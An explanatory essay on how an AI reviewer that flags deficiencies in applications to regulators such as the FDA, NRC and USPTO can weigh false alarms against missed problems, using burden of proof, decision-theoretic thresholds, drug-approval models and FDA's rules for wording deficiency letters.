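# How an AI reviewer should weigh false alarms against missed problems when it flags deficiencies for a regulator

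## What a deficiency is and who has to prove what

A company needs a government agency's permission to sell many kinds of medical device or build a nuclear reactor, and an inventor needs an agency's approval to get a patent. The applicant files documents, and the agency's staff check them against the law. A deficiency is something missing, inadequate or wrong in the application that bears on the agency's decision. Some agencies now do part of this checking with an AI reviewer, a system that reports possible deficiencies, called flags, to a human reviewer. A flag is a false alarm if the problem it reports doesn't exist or doesn't matter to the decision, and it wastes the applicant's time and money. A miss is a real deficiency that the AI reviewer fails to flag, which may harm the public.

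The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the word a little differently. Its guidance on medical device applications, *Developing and Responding to Deficiencies in Accordance with the Least Burdensome Provisions* (2022), uses "deficiency" to mean the agency's request for additional information it needs to make a decision. The fault and the request usually go together, but staff can send a request when there is no fault or overlook a fault and send nothing.

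### One application from filing to decision

On March 31, 2025, Long Mott Energy, a subsidiary of the chemical company Dow, applied to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a permit to build four gas-cooled reactors in Calhoun County, Texas. The NRC staff first checked whether the application contained enough information to begin a detailed review. In a May 12 letter, *Acceptance for Docketing of the Long Mott Generating Station Construction Permit Application* (2025), they concluded that it did, even though part of the site description relied on regional data. The company had promised to supply site-specific data later and expected them to confirm what it had already filed. The NRC kept the right to hold audits, request more information and revise its conclusions if the new data contradicted the earlier filing.

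A month later, NRC's *Long Mott Generating Station Construction Permit Application Review Schedule and Resource Estimate* (2025) put the work at about 28,500 staff hours and $1.3 million in contractor support. The staff were due to draft their safety evaluation and identify gaps in the information by February 2026, and the company committed to answering any formal request within 30 days. In *Long Mott Generating Station Construction Permit Application Review Status*, the NRC's project manager, Muñiz (2026), reported that the draft was complete, the site data had arrived, and the staff were settling the remaining questions through an audit. Nuclear News' *NRC board to hear challenges to Dow's Long Mott application* (2026) announced that a licensing board would hear arguments against the application that same month.

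The NRC finished its environmental review in May 2026 and released the final safety evaluation on October 30, according to World Nuclear News' *Texas SMR plant moves to final permitting stage* (2026). The Commission, which makes the decision after the staff give their recommendation, issued the construction permit in November, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). The company will need a separate licence to fuel or operate the reactors.

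An AI reviewer's flag belongs after the filing and before the agency writes to the applicant. NRC staff slides describe a "Technical Reviewer Companion" that the agency has been developing with its reactor and containment reviewers, testing prompts on current applications. Another prompt in the slides tells a model to sort the sections of a sample application into three bins using the agency's criteria and explain each choice. The NRC's *AI Use Case Inventory* describes such tools as assisting staff in their regulatory work. Flags could affect a lot of correspondence. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, analysed more than 1,200 documents from advanced-reactor applications and found that information requests and audits dominate the NRC's dealings with applicants.

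FDA is further along, at least in the number of people involved. More than 70% of its staff have used its AI tool, Elsa, according to an agency figure cited in a law firm's note, Hogan Lovells' *FDA says agentic AI is used for premarket reviews*. Under the 2022 guidance, a human reviewer who accepts a flag can raise it by phone or email while the review continues, if the point is minor, or send a formal deficiency letter, which puts the application on hold until the applicant answers. A letter generally contains at least one major issue, meaning one that would rule out a favorable decision if the applicant left it unresolved, and a supervisor reviews each letter before it goes out. The applicant may then send the data, offer other information that settles the point, or explain why the point does not affect the decision.

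So a flag must pass a human reviewer, and for a formal letter a supervisor as well, before it reaches the applicant. How much these people decide is less certain. Another law firm's article, King & Spalding's *5 Open Questions About FDA's AI-Assisted Review Plans*, asks whether AI will support the decision or unduly influence it, and whether applicants will know that FDA used it.

### Burden and standard of proof

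The meaning of a gap in the file depends on two legal rules. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is not good enough, and the standard of proof determines how strong the evidence must be for that side to succeed.

In medical device approval the burden is on the manufacturer. Under Code of Federal Regulations' *21 CFR § 860.7* (2012), a manufacturer may submit any form of evidence, but FDA relies only on valid scientific evidence when it determines whether there is "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. The agency weighs the probable benefit to health against the probable injury or illness. It does not have to show that the device is dangerous. If the evidence for a necessary finding is absent, FDA cannot make the finding, however good the device may be, and that is why a gap in the file can itself be a deficiency. (It is not always one, because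 the law also limits what FDA may ask for.)

Reactor licensing has the same structure, and NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation Related to the Long Mott Energy, LLC, Construction Permit* (2026) is an example of a completed review. The staff found reasonable assurance that the final design will conform to the design basis with an adequate margin for safety, and that the company can build the plant in conformity with the permit, the Atomic Energy Act and the Commission's regulations. They also found that the company was financially and technically qualified, and that the application met the applicable legal requirements and generally conformed to NRC guidance, "with acceptable variances".

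The first finding rests on the *preliminary* design, so an AI reviewer that flagged every unfinished detail would be applying the test for an operating licence to a construction permit. The staff did not treat a departure from guidance as a deficiency where they judged the variance acceptable. An AI reviewer that reports only a mismatch with a guidance document has therefore not yet identified a problem. It would also be making up a standard if it translated "reasonable assurance" into "95% safe", because the findings don't give a percentage.

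In US patent examination, by contrast, the examiner bears the initial burden, as the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, explained in *In re Hans Oetiker* (1992). The examiner must present a *prima facie* case of unpatentability, which means enough evidence and reasoning to justify a refusal if the applicant gave no answer. If the examiner does so, the applicant must then come forward with evidence or argument. After the applicant responds, the examiner decides on the whole record by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning what is more likely than not.

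The usual example is obviousness. An invention cannot be patented if it would have been obvious to a skilled person in the field. According to the USPTO's manual for examiners, reproduced in Wiki Law School's *MPEP 2142*, the applicant does not have to submit evidence of nonobviousness if the examiner makes no *prima facie* case. The USPTO also tells examiners in the manual that stating a principle such as "structural similarity", without explaining how it applies to the facts, is generally not enough to make that case.

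A concurring opinion in *In Re Hans Oetiker* distinguishes two duties that are often both called the "burden of proof". The burden of production is the duty to put evidence forward at a given stage, and the burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker. On obviousness, the examiner has the burden of persuasion and therefore has to produce evidence first. The opinion also warns against treating the *prima facie* case as the final question. The final question is whether the applicant has met the statutory requirements on the whole record.

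Whether missing evidence is a deficiency depends on who has to prove what. Suppose an AI reviewer notices that an application contains no data comparing the product with an earlier one. In a device review, this may be a complete and useful flag if the decision requires the comparison. In a patent examination, the same observation is not a useful flag at the outset, because the applicant does not yet owe anyone a comparison. The AI reviewer first has to find the earlier invention, show which features match and explain why a skilled person would have made the remaining changes. A gap in that reasoning counts against the flag. The applicant's silence counts against the applicant only after the examiner has made the case. Enforcement also starts with the burden on the agency, which has to bring evidence that the firm broke a rule.

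### Two probabilities

An AI reviewer's uncertainty about what a file contains is largely separate from its uncertainty about the product. One of FDA's model deficiencies concerns a home-use device with a detachable lithium-ion battery. The applicant had tested the complete device against electrostatic discharge but had not tested the battery on its own, and a damaged battery can burn a patient or interrupt treatment. An AI reviewer reading that file could be right to be 98% sure that the separate test report is absent and to think it only 5% likely that the battery is unsafe.

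If the AI reviewer gives a single figure for its "confidence", a human reviewer may not know whether it means the probability that the file is deficient or the probability that the device is dangerous. A reviewer who sees 5% may discard a flag that is almost certainly correct about the file, and one who sees 98% may conclude that the device is almost certainly dangerous. The probability of danger can also be the higher of the two, since a complete and honest file may describe a device that injures many of its users.

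Which probability matters depends on who has to prove what. Where the applicant must show reasonable assurance, a reviewer has reason enough to ask for a necessary report if it is very probably missing, even if the product is very probably safe. To refuse a patent, the examiner must ultimately be persuaded that the invention is more likely than not unpatentable, and being certain that something is missing from the file is not enough.

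A flag can be right about what is in the file and still not identify a real deficiency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI reviewer is 98% sure a report is missing from the file. If it is missing, there is a 70% chance that its absence matters to the decision, and if it matters, an 80% chance that the applicant has no good justification for leaving it out. The probability that the flag identifies a real deficiency is the product of the three, about 55%.

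### Kinds of false alarm and kinds of miss

Each factor in that multiplication corresponds to a way a flag can be wrong. The simplest false alarm is a mistake about what the file contains, such as when the AI reviewer reports a missing test that is actually in Appendix C. Anyone with the documents can check this, often in minutes.

Other flags are true but immaterial. The report is absent, but the decision does not depend on it. Recognising these flags takes more knowledge, because whether a gap matters depends on the decision being made. An AI reviewer that read the Long Mott application in spring 2025 could have correctly flagged the missing site-specific data. That gap did not matter enough to stop the staff from beginning the review, but it might well have mattered for the final safety evaluation if the data had never come.

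An applicant may also have a good answer to a flag that is true and relevant. In one example from FDA's guidance, the applicant had not tested the puncture rate of a handpiece, although a regulation required it. The applicant replied that the device was a modification of its own earlier product and that none of the changes affected the puncture rate, so the old results still applied. (FDA cautions that it would not necessarily accept the justifications in its examples.) It is debatable whether such a flag should count as a false alarm. The AI reviewer should have found the justification if it was already in the application. Otherwise, the flag put something on record that the agency needed, and penalizing such flags in scoring will discourage an AI reviewer from asking reasonable questions. It is fairest to count these cases separately.

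An AI reviewer needs different checks to catch missing and inadequate documents. To catch a missing document, it needs to know what the application should contain. FDA gives the example of a reusable device whose labeling had no instructions for cleaning and preparing it between patients. An inadequate document is harder to catch because it has the right title and is in the right place. In another FDA example, a manufacturer tested its bone cement in a cadaver with healthy bone but sought approval for use in osteoporotic bone, which is more porous and lets cement leak more easily. That report would have passed a checklist, so the AI reviewer has to compare the test with the proposed use.

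A document can also be present but wrong, with a false figure, calculation or conclusion. One applicant in the guidance argued that good results from coating tests made particle testing unnecessary. FDA replied that changes to the device's dimensions and coating could release more particles, whatever the coating tests had shown. To catch such an error, the AI reviewer has to redo the reasoning or compare one part of the file with another. The law does not treat omissions as innocent either. Code of Federal Regulations' *21 CFR Part 814* (2015), which governs premarket approval of devices, includes silence and omission alongside false affirmation in its definition of a statement of material fact.

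### Measuring the errors

An item is one requirement checked against one application, and every item an AI reviewer examines ends in one of four outcomes. The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 items.

| | Flag | No flag |
|---|---|---|
| **Real deficiency** | Correct flag: 45 | Miss: 5 |
| **No deficiency that matters** | False alarm: 95 | Correctly left alone: 855 |

The base rate is the share of all items that are deficient, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of real deficiencies that the AI reviewer flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of sound items that it correctly leaves unflagged, here 855 of 950, also 90%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here only 45 of 140, or 32%.

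The last figure often surprises people when a system is "90% accurate" on both counts. It results from the base rate: sound items outnumber deficient ones by 19 to 1, so a 10% error rate among sound items produces more false flags than there are real deficiencies. If 200 of the 1,000 items were deficient, precision would rise to 69% with the same sensitivity and specificity. An AI reviewer may therefore seem less accurate on well-prepared applications than on poor ones, even when its sensitivity and specificity are the same for both. Precision is also the easiest of these figures for an agency to obtain, because its staff look at the flags anyway. To measure sensitivity, somebody has to find the deficiencies that the AI reviewer did not flag.

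Calibration is the match between the confidence an AI reviewer states in its flags and how often they are right, so about 70% of the flags given 70% confidence should turn out right. It doesn't measure whether the reviewer can tell good flags from bad. An AI reviewer that gave every flag in the table a confidence of 32% would be perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but no help to a person deciding which to read first. Each confidence figure also has to refer to a specific claim. "The battery report is absent" and "the absence matters to the decision" need separate figures, and an agency has to check the first against the file and the second against the judgment of its reviewers and the applicant's reply.

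## How unequal costs set the point at which a problem is worth flagging

A flag is worth raising when its probability of being right exceeds the AI reviewer's flagging threshold, which depends on how much harm a false alarm would do compared with a missed problem. A flag with a 30% chance of being right is worth raising if the problem could injure patients, but probably isn't if the problem is a wrong page number.

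### The basic rule

Let *p* be the probability that a deficiency is real, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Suppose for now that a flag goes straight to the applicant, and that nobody else will find the problem if the AI reviewer stays silent. Raising the flag has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, because it does harm only if there is no deficiency. Staying silent has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. The flag is worth raising when the cost of silence is greater, which rearranges to:

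*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed problem is as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging a problem is a 50% probability that it is real. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. Only this ratio matters, so making both errors twice as bad doesn't change the threshold.

John Kaplan, a law professor, proposed the same rule in 1968 for convictions rather than flags, to decide how sure a jury should be before it convicts. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13: Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"* gives the formula as P > 1/(1 + Dg/Di), where P is the probability of guilt, Dg the harm of acquitting a guilty person, and Di the harm of convicting an innocent one. Ligertwood's *The Uncertainty of Proof* applies it to the jurist William Blackstone's view that ten guilty people should go free rather than one innocent person be convicted. If a wrongful conviction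 is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the jury needs a probability above 10/11, or about 91%. For a regulator that fears misses more than false alarms, the same formula gives a low threshold.

Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, points out that high stakes make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals worse, so stakes alone can't determine how much evidence to require. Kaplow also compares legal decisions with medical ones. The decision to operate shouldn't rest only on whether a patient is more than 50% likely to be ill, because it also matters how much surgery would help a sick patient or harm a healthy one. Kaplow considers licensing and drug approval close to the medical case because the agency is deciding what to allow in future, not punishing past conduct. An examiner should be surer that a driver is safe before licensing them to carry hazardous substances than before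 giving them an ordinary licence.

### A flag that a person will check

In practice a human reviewer checks each flag before it reaches the applicant, which changes the calculation. A true flag helps only if the reviewer would otherwise have missed the problem, so let its gain, *B*, be *M* times the chance of that miss. Let *V* be the agency's cost of checking a flag, whether true or false. Let *s* be the chance that a false flag survives the check and reaches the applicant, at a cost of *F*.

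The expected value of showing the flag is then *pB* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*sF*. It is positive when:

*p* > (*V* + *sF*) / (*B* + *sF*)

OpenAI uses a similar formula for AI code review.

In an invented example, a miss costs 100 and a false alarm that reaches the applicant costs 20. The reviewer has an even chance of finding the problem alone, so *B* is 50. Checking a flag costs 1, and one false flag in ten gets past the check. The threshold for a private note to the reviewer is then 3/52, or about 6%. A demand sent to the applicant based on the finding alone falls under the basic rule, so its threshold is 20/120, or about 17%. A finding with a 10% chance of being right therefore justifies a private note but not a demand.

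A finding that did not justify a letter before the check may justify one afterwards. If the reviewer recognises every real deficiency and lets through one in ten false flags, a finding that had a 10% chance of being right before the check has about a 53% chance once it passes.

The threshold for a note is sensitive to the people who receive it. The table changes one of the invented numbers at a time.

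| Assumption | Threshold for a note |
|---|---|
| Starting values | 3/52, about 6% |
| The reviewer would find nine problems in ten alone (*B* = 10) | 3/12, or 25% |
| Checking costs five times as much (*V* = 5) | 7/52, about 13% |
| Half of false flags survive the check (*s* = 0.5) | 11/60, about 18% |
| The reviewer dismisses one true flag in five (*B* = 40) | 3/42, about 7% |
| Every false flag survives, though checking still costs 1 (*s* = 1) | 21/70, or 30% |

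An AI reviewer should use a lower threshold for the kinds of problem people tend to overlook. If the two would do equal harm, a contradiction between appendices 400 pages apart should have a lower threshold than a missing form that is on the agency's own checklist. The last row describes a reviewer who approves whatever the software reports. A note to that reviewer has the same effect as a letter, but it needs a higher probability than the letter's 17% because half of the problems would have been found anyway.

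The formula is also too simple because it treats each flag separately. Fifty weak notes on one application may make the reviewer tired or dismissive, which raises *V* and *s* for all of them. An agency that sets its threshold at 6% should expect to revise it once staff have worked with the resulting flags.

Doctors face the same choice when they can order a test before treating. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one the doctor should do nothing, between the two the doctor should test, and above the upper one the doctor should treat without testing. The reviewer's check corresponds to the test, and like most tests it can miss real problems and raise false alarms. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* accounts for both errors by including the test's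 sensitivity and specificity in the equations.

The invented numbers also give an upper threshold. Checking a flag before sending it costs 1 and avoids nine-tenths of the false alarm cost, or 18 × (1 − *p*), so the check costs more than it saves when *p* is above about 94%. An agency may still want a person to look at every letter, because someone has to be accountable for it.

### Choosing between two settings

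Few agencies will know *p* exactly for each flag. More often, they will choose between settings of a system and observe the results. The comparison below uses the earlier example of 1,000 items, 50 of them deficient, as setting A and adds a second invented setting.

| | Correct flags | False alarms | Misses | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 45 | 95 | 5 | 32% |
| Setting B | 40 | 30 | 10 | 57% |

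Setting A isn't good enough for letters, even though its precision of 32% is well above the 17% a letter needs, because precision is an average over strong and weak flags. Moving from B to A adds 70 flags, of which only 5 (about 7%) are right, which is enough for a note but not for a letter.

The totals lead to the same conclusion. If every flag goes out as a letter, A costs 2,400 (5 misses at 100 and 95 false alarms at 20) and B costs 1,600. If the flags are notes, A's 70 extra flags gain 250 from the five real deficiencies but cost 70 to check and 130 in false alarms that the checks miss, so A is better by 50. Net benefit, a measure used to evaluate medical prediction models, is based on the same kind of comparison.

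The better setting depends on the base rate, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If 200 of the 1,000 items were deficient, moving from B to A would add about 75 flags, of which 20 (27%) would be correct, and A would be better even for letters. If only 10 items were deficient, the move would add one correct flag and about 68 false ones, and B would be better even for notes.

A threshold on a well-calibrated probability doesn't need to change when deficiencies become more or less common, because the probability already reflects how common they are. But an agency that tunes a fixed cut-off on a model's raw score using badly prepared applications will get too many false alarms when well-prepared ones arrive, because the cut-off doesn't adjust for the lower rate of deficiencies. Kaplow notes that some lawyers are uneasy about using base rates, and replies that a doctor who ignored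 them when reading a test would be making an obvious mistake.

### What the probability is about

Because the burden of proof differs, in a device review *p* concerns whether the file is adequate, while in a patent examination it concerns whether the invention is unpatentable.

The danger of the product should be counted in *M*. Suppose the home-use device's detachable battery, which the applicant never tested separately, has a 5% chance of being unsafe. If approving an unsafe battery would cost 2,000, and the missing test would have exposed it, the expected cost of missing this deficiency is 5% of 2,000, or 100. An AI reviewer that used the 5% as *p* would find it below the 17% threshold and not flag the deficiency, although the file almost certainly lacks a test that the decision needs.

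Although the burden is on the applicant, not every doubt is a deficiency, because "reasonable assurance" leaves room for some doubt. The unfinished details of the Long Mott design, for instance, did not prevent a construction permit. The AI reviewer therefore has to estimate the probability that the evidence falls short of reasonable assurance.

The flagging threshold is also different from the standard of proof. A patent examiner may look into a problem that is only 6% likely to be real, but may not refuse a patent over one that is 6% or even 17% likely, however much harm a bad patent would do. The formula applies only to decisions for which the law sets no standard, such as whether a reviewer should spend an hour on a question.

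This partly answers the objection that applicants have rights that costs do not capture. Ligertwood illustrates the objection with a series of burglaries and a suspect who has a bad record, no job and no family. A jury that followed Kaplan's formula might decide that convicting him wrongly would do little harm, while freeing him if he were guilty would do a great deal, and so convict him on slight evidence, which the law has never allowed. Tribe's *Trial by Mathematics* goes further, concluding that mathematical methods conflict too deeply with other important values for courts to use them generally in trials.

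The same problem can arise with licence applicants, although they aren't on trial. A small firm with a poor record and few customers could face a lower threshold than a large one, because its applications are more often deficient and fewer people would miss its product. Some of this difference is legitimate. If a laboratory has falsified data before, its new data deserve a closer look. But it would be unfair to treat delay to a small firm as less serious because the firm is in no position to complain. One workable safeguard is to set costs by the type of decision and deficiency, regardless of the applicant, and to let an applicant's history affect *p* only where the law makes it relevant.

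Rights also limit what a letter may contain. If the law does not permit the agency to ask for a certain test, the request is improper whatever the value of *M*. The objection is weaker for a private note, which requires nothing of the applicant, although some false notes will pass the check and become demands.

### Drug approval as a worked case

Drug regulation has the most developed attempt to quantify the harm from each kind of error. Before approving a drug, the FDA usually wants a trial result that an ineffective drug would produce by chance no more than 2.5% of the time. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the limit that would minimise expected harm to patients. For pancreatic cancer, which had no effective treatment, it was 23.9% to 27.8%, about ten times the standard. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was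 1.2% to 1.5%, stricter than the standard.

In trial statistics, approving an ineffective drug is a "false positive". For a regulator looking for problems, that error is a miss, and rejecting an effective drug is the false alarm. The result for pancreatic cancer therefore means the regulator should accept many more misses to avoid false alarms.

An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), also titled *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, sets out the method. They scored each disease's severity from 0 to 1, using US figures from 2010 on deaths, disability and the number of people affected. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. They scored the side effects of medical treatment at 0.07 and used that figure for every drug. They assumed that, before its trial, each drug had an even chance of working, and then found the trial size and pass mark with the lowest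 expected harm.

For pancreatic cancer, wrongly rejecting a drug costs 0.71 per patient and wrongly approving one costs 0.07, so under the basic rule the regulator should reject only if it is more than 91% sure that the drug doesn't work. For prostate cancer, the threshold is about 42%. An AI reviewer that used a single threshold for every drug application would therefore have the wrong threshold for at least one of these cancers.

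Montazerhodjat and Lo also count delay as a harm. In their model, adding 1,000 patients to each arm of a trial does 4% as much harm as rejecting an effective drug, because everyone with the disease waits longer. The best trial for a pancreatic cancer drug has 1,027 patients in each arm, compared with 2,414 for prostate cancer. A request for more data therefore harms patients as well as the company, and the harm is greatest when the disease is most severe.

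These results come from a model with some crude inputs. A drug with unusually dangerous side effects should not get the average score of 0.07, and prostate cancer's low severity partly reflects the treatments that already exist. The direction of the results is more trustworthy than the exact numbers. FDA has stayed closer to the conventional approach. According to *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a commentary on the agency's new guidance, the first method the agency proposes for designing these trials is still to calibrate them to the rate at which ineffective drugs pass.

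### Lives and money on one scale

Montazerhodjat and Lo measure the harm from both kinds of error in terms of health and leave out money. An agency setting a threshold for deficiency letters has a harder problem, because a false alarm mostly costs a company money, while a missed problem may kill someone. Many people object to measuring money and lives on the same scale.

The threshold depends heavily on which costs are counted and how they are valued. Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013), in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, calculated how likely malaria has to be before a health worker in rural Burkina Faso should treat a patient with fever. Counting only deaths from the disease and from the drug, the threshold for patients aged five and over was 7.1%. When they added the price of the drug, about €2, and valued an averted death at €3,150, it rose to 52.5%.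 At €525 per averted death, the drug was not worth giving even to a patient who certainly had malaria. With a cheaper drug, the threshold at the higher value was 10.3%. For children under five, who are far more likely to die of untreated malaria, the threshold was 0.3% counting only deaths, and 1.1% when money was included at the higher value.

Leaving out the €3,150 doesn't remove the comparison, though anyone who finds the figure offensive has a point. Every threshold between 0 and 100% implies a ratio of costs, since *M*/*F* equals (1 − *p*)/*p* at the threshold. An agency that sends letters at 10% is treating a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, even if nobody has said so.

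A rough range for the costs is often enough. Suppose officials agree that a miss costs 100 but can't agree whether a false alarm costs 10 or 40. The threshold for sending a letter is then somewhere between a 9% and a 29% probability that the problem is real. Everyone can agree to send findings above 29% and hold back those below 9%, so they disagree only about the findings in between. If there are many of those, it may be easier to investigate them further than to agree on the relative costs.

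### Firms that never apply

In the formulas, the set of applications is fixed, but Kaplow objects that legal thresholds also change what people do beforehand. A standard that makes it easy to punish people deters some harmful acts and some harmless ones, and the best standard depends on how many of each it deters. Kaplow treats approval decisions as a mixed case because they regulate future conduct, but a company also considers its chances of approval when deciding whether to develop a drug.

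*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives a hypothetical example of how the standard for approval can deter companies from testing drugs they know are ineffective. A trial costs $10 million, and an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of passing. If approval brings $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective loses $5 million on average by running the trial, so it doesn't run one. If approval brings $1 billion, the same company gains $40 million on average, so it does. With 20 such companies for each one that has an effective drug, and an 80% chance that an effective drug passes, 56% of approved drugs would be ineffective. Cutting an ineffective drug's chance of passing to 0.5% would make the trial lose money on average again, even if approval brings $1 billion.

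Strictness can also drive away good products. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, model companies that decide whether to apply and how large a trial to run. They find a critical pass mark at which every company with a better-than-baseline product applies and no company with a worse one does. A stricter test than this keeps out no more bad products, and it discourages good ones with low revenue. For a cancer drug with revenue of around $5 billion, they put the critical pass mark between 0.1 and 0.2, compared with the usual 0.05. This estimate uses rough public figures on costs, and the model assumes that a company knows how good its own product is.

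In the model, loosening a strict standard can raise the failure rate among good products that apply, even while fewer good products are lost overall. The rate rises because the products that newly apply are only slightly better than the baseline and often fail. An agency that sees more good products failing can therefore easily misread its own records as showing that more are being lost.

Both models concern trial standards. A deficiency letter usually costs far less than a trial, so an AI reviewer's threshold probably affects who applies less than trial standards do, but it still has some effect. Needless questions make every application more expensive, which matters most for products with thin margins, such as drugs for rare diseases. An AI reviewer that rarely questions anything may attract weaker applications, which raises the base rate. The estimate of *F* should therefore include an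 allowance for applications that companies never submit, and an agency should re-estimate the base rate after it changes a threshold.

### Blame for visible misses

Officials bear more of the cost of a missed problem than of a false alarm. If an agency approves a harmful product, the victims can be identified and the approval traced to the official who signed it, whereas people who would have benefited from a delayed product may never find out. Kaplow lists embarrassment about exposed error among the influences on public enforcers, and an official who fears it will set the threshold for flagging a problem lower than the public's interest requires.

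Two examples come from Congress's scrutiny of FDA drug approvals. FDAnews' *Von Eschenbach Defends Agency Decisions Before House Subcommittee* describes an FDA commissioner answering questions about the antibiotic Ketek, including whether data from a fraudulent trial had played a part in its approval. Pharmaceutical Executive's *FDA Interactions with Industry Under the Microscope* covers a congressional report on Aduhelm, a drug that FDA approved despite questionable evidence that it worked and opposition from some of the agency's units.

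A regulator can also be blamed for delay if the people waiting are organised. A statement published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in July criticised FDA for reversing direction and demanding a new trial, which advocates and scientists considered unethical, of a gene therapy for Huntington's disease. Patients with a fatal disease and a specific therapy to wait for can draw public attention to a delay in a way that customers for a slightly better infusion pump probably can't.

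The figures from drug approval only partly fit a bias towards caution. The 2.5% standard was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases that Montazerhodjat and Lo examined, and too lenient for the other five, including diabetes and breast cancer. Fear of blame would not explain a standard that is too lenient for common chronic diseases, whereas applying one conventional number to every disease explains both the excess strictness and the excess leniency.

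An AI trained on an agency's past decisions may learn any bias in them. Suppose staff send letters about findings that turn out to matter only one time in 20. They are acting as if a miss were 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A model trained to predict which findings led to a letter will reproduce that ratio, even though no one chose it, and the model will look accurate when the agency tests it on other letters sent the same way.

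The remedy is to train the model to estimate whether a finding was correct and whether it mattered to the decision, and to have the agency apply the costs afterwards. This keeps the cost ratio out of the model's weights, where nobody can inspect it. Some bias remains, because the record of what "mattered" also comes from officials and omits problems that nobody noticed. Some of the harm from public blame is real, since an agency that loses the public's trust does its job worse. If officials want to count that harm, they can include it openly in *M*.

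### Who should set the ratio

Ligertwood asks the same question about courts and reports the view of earlier writers on evidence that the standard of proof is a question of law that someone must settle in advance, so the fact-finder decides only whether the probability reaches it. Ligertwood doubts that a judge sitting alone can keep the two steps separate, because the judge can't state either the standard or the probability precisely. An AI reviewer can, because its software can store the estimated probability and the cost ratio as separate values, and different people can be responsible for each.

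The legislature should continue to set the burden of proof, the standard and the limits on what an agency may demand. It is badly placed to go further, because a standard like "reasonable assurance" has to cover both tongue depressors and heart valves. If a statute fixed a ratio for weighing missed problems against false alarms, that ratio would soon be wrong for most of the items an AI reviewer examines.

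The AI's vendor should not decide how heavily to weigh missed problems against false alarms, though it may do so by accident, because any default threshold implies a weighting. The vendor also has its own reasons to prefer few complaints about false alarms or an impressive number of catches. It should supply the probabilities, with evidence that they are calibrated, and let the agency change the threshold and see the effect.

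That leaves the agency, which knows the products, hears from both patients and companies, and answers to the legislature and the courts. It should set a ratio for each broad class of finding and publish it with reasons. People will certainly disagree about the ratios. As Montazerhodjat and Lo observe, patients dying of pancreatic cancer may worry less about an experimental drug's side effects than the shareholders who would pay for the lawsuits do. Publishing the ratio would at least give both groups a number to dispute. Some applicants will adjust to it, as they already do to other standards that agencies announce.

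Kaplow concedes that the quantities needed to set an ideal threshold are hard to find, so an agency may do better to start with the ratio it already uses. Montazerhodjat and Lo worked backwards from a conventional trial, with a 2.5% standard and a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works, to find the kind of disease for which it would be optimal. That disease would have a severity of 0.02 and about 17,500 patients, making it milder than any of the 25 diseases they studied. An agency could do the same with its letters by sampling the weakest findings that staff still sent out, estimating how many were right, and asking its leadership whether they would defend the resulting ratio.

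Even a well-chosen ratio will be wrong for some applications. A human reviewer who knows that a delay would keep the only available treatment from dying patients should be able to depart from the ratio and record why.

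## How agencies require deficiencies to be written, and how an AI should word them

A flag that clears the threshold can still do harm if it is poorly worded. A vague request may lead an applicant to run the wrong test, and a vague flag may force a human reviewer to reread half the file to check it. FDA has written rules for its own staff on how to word deficiencies, and most of them suit an AI reviewer too.

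### The four elements

In its 2022 guidance on device applications, FDA asks staff to put four elements in every deficiency:

1. what the applicant submitted, with the page or section;
2. the specific issue, meaning what is missing, inadequate or of concern;
3. the basis, which covers the effect on the decision and, where one exists, a reference to the relevant part of a rule, guidance document or recognised standard;
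4. an explicit request for the information that would settle the issue, with other ways of settling it if there are any.

The bone cement example has all four. FDA noted that the applicant had not tested the cement in osteoporotic bone, and explained that a leak in the spine can compress nerve roots or cause a pulmonary embolism. It asked the applicant to test the cement in worst-case bone or, if the applicant didn't intend to sell it for patients with osteoporosis, to remove that use from the application. The applicant removed the use, which avoided a study and still protected the patients.

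That deficiency cites no rule. Under the guidance, staff should explain the effect on the decision whether or not they have a reference to cite. This is important for an AI reviewer, which can easily cite a regulation without explaining why the gap matters.

Staff who assess drug quality follow the same four parts under FDA's internal manual *Using Four-Part Harmony in Quality-Related Assessment Communications* (2023). Under the manual, they may also write "must" or "required" about a statute or regulation, but only "should" or "recommend" about a guidance document or standard, because an applicant may satisfy the law another way. An AI reviewer should therefore store the legal status of each rule it cites. If it presents a recommendation as a requirement, it raises a false alarm even when it has read the file correctly.

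### How often staff follow the rules

An FDA audit found that staff gave a basis for deficiencies 25% of the time in fiscal year 2019 and 50% in 2020, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. FDA said the audit had applied a higher standard, and has since reported 90%. The draft of its next agreement with industry, *MDUFA Performance Goals and Procedures, Fiscal Years 2028 Through 2032*, commits the agency to 95%, with a yearly audit and a survey of companies that receive letters. An AI reviewer that learned to write from the 2019 letters would usually leave out the basis.

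FDA began work in September 2023 on an AI tool to check the language of deficiency letters. *Four Part Harmony Identification*, the tool's entry in the inventory of FDA's parent department, HHS, gives the expected benefit as less staff time spent finding wording problems. The entry listed the tool as still in acquisition or development, with no implementation date (HHS, 2024).

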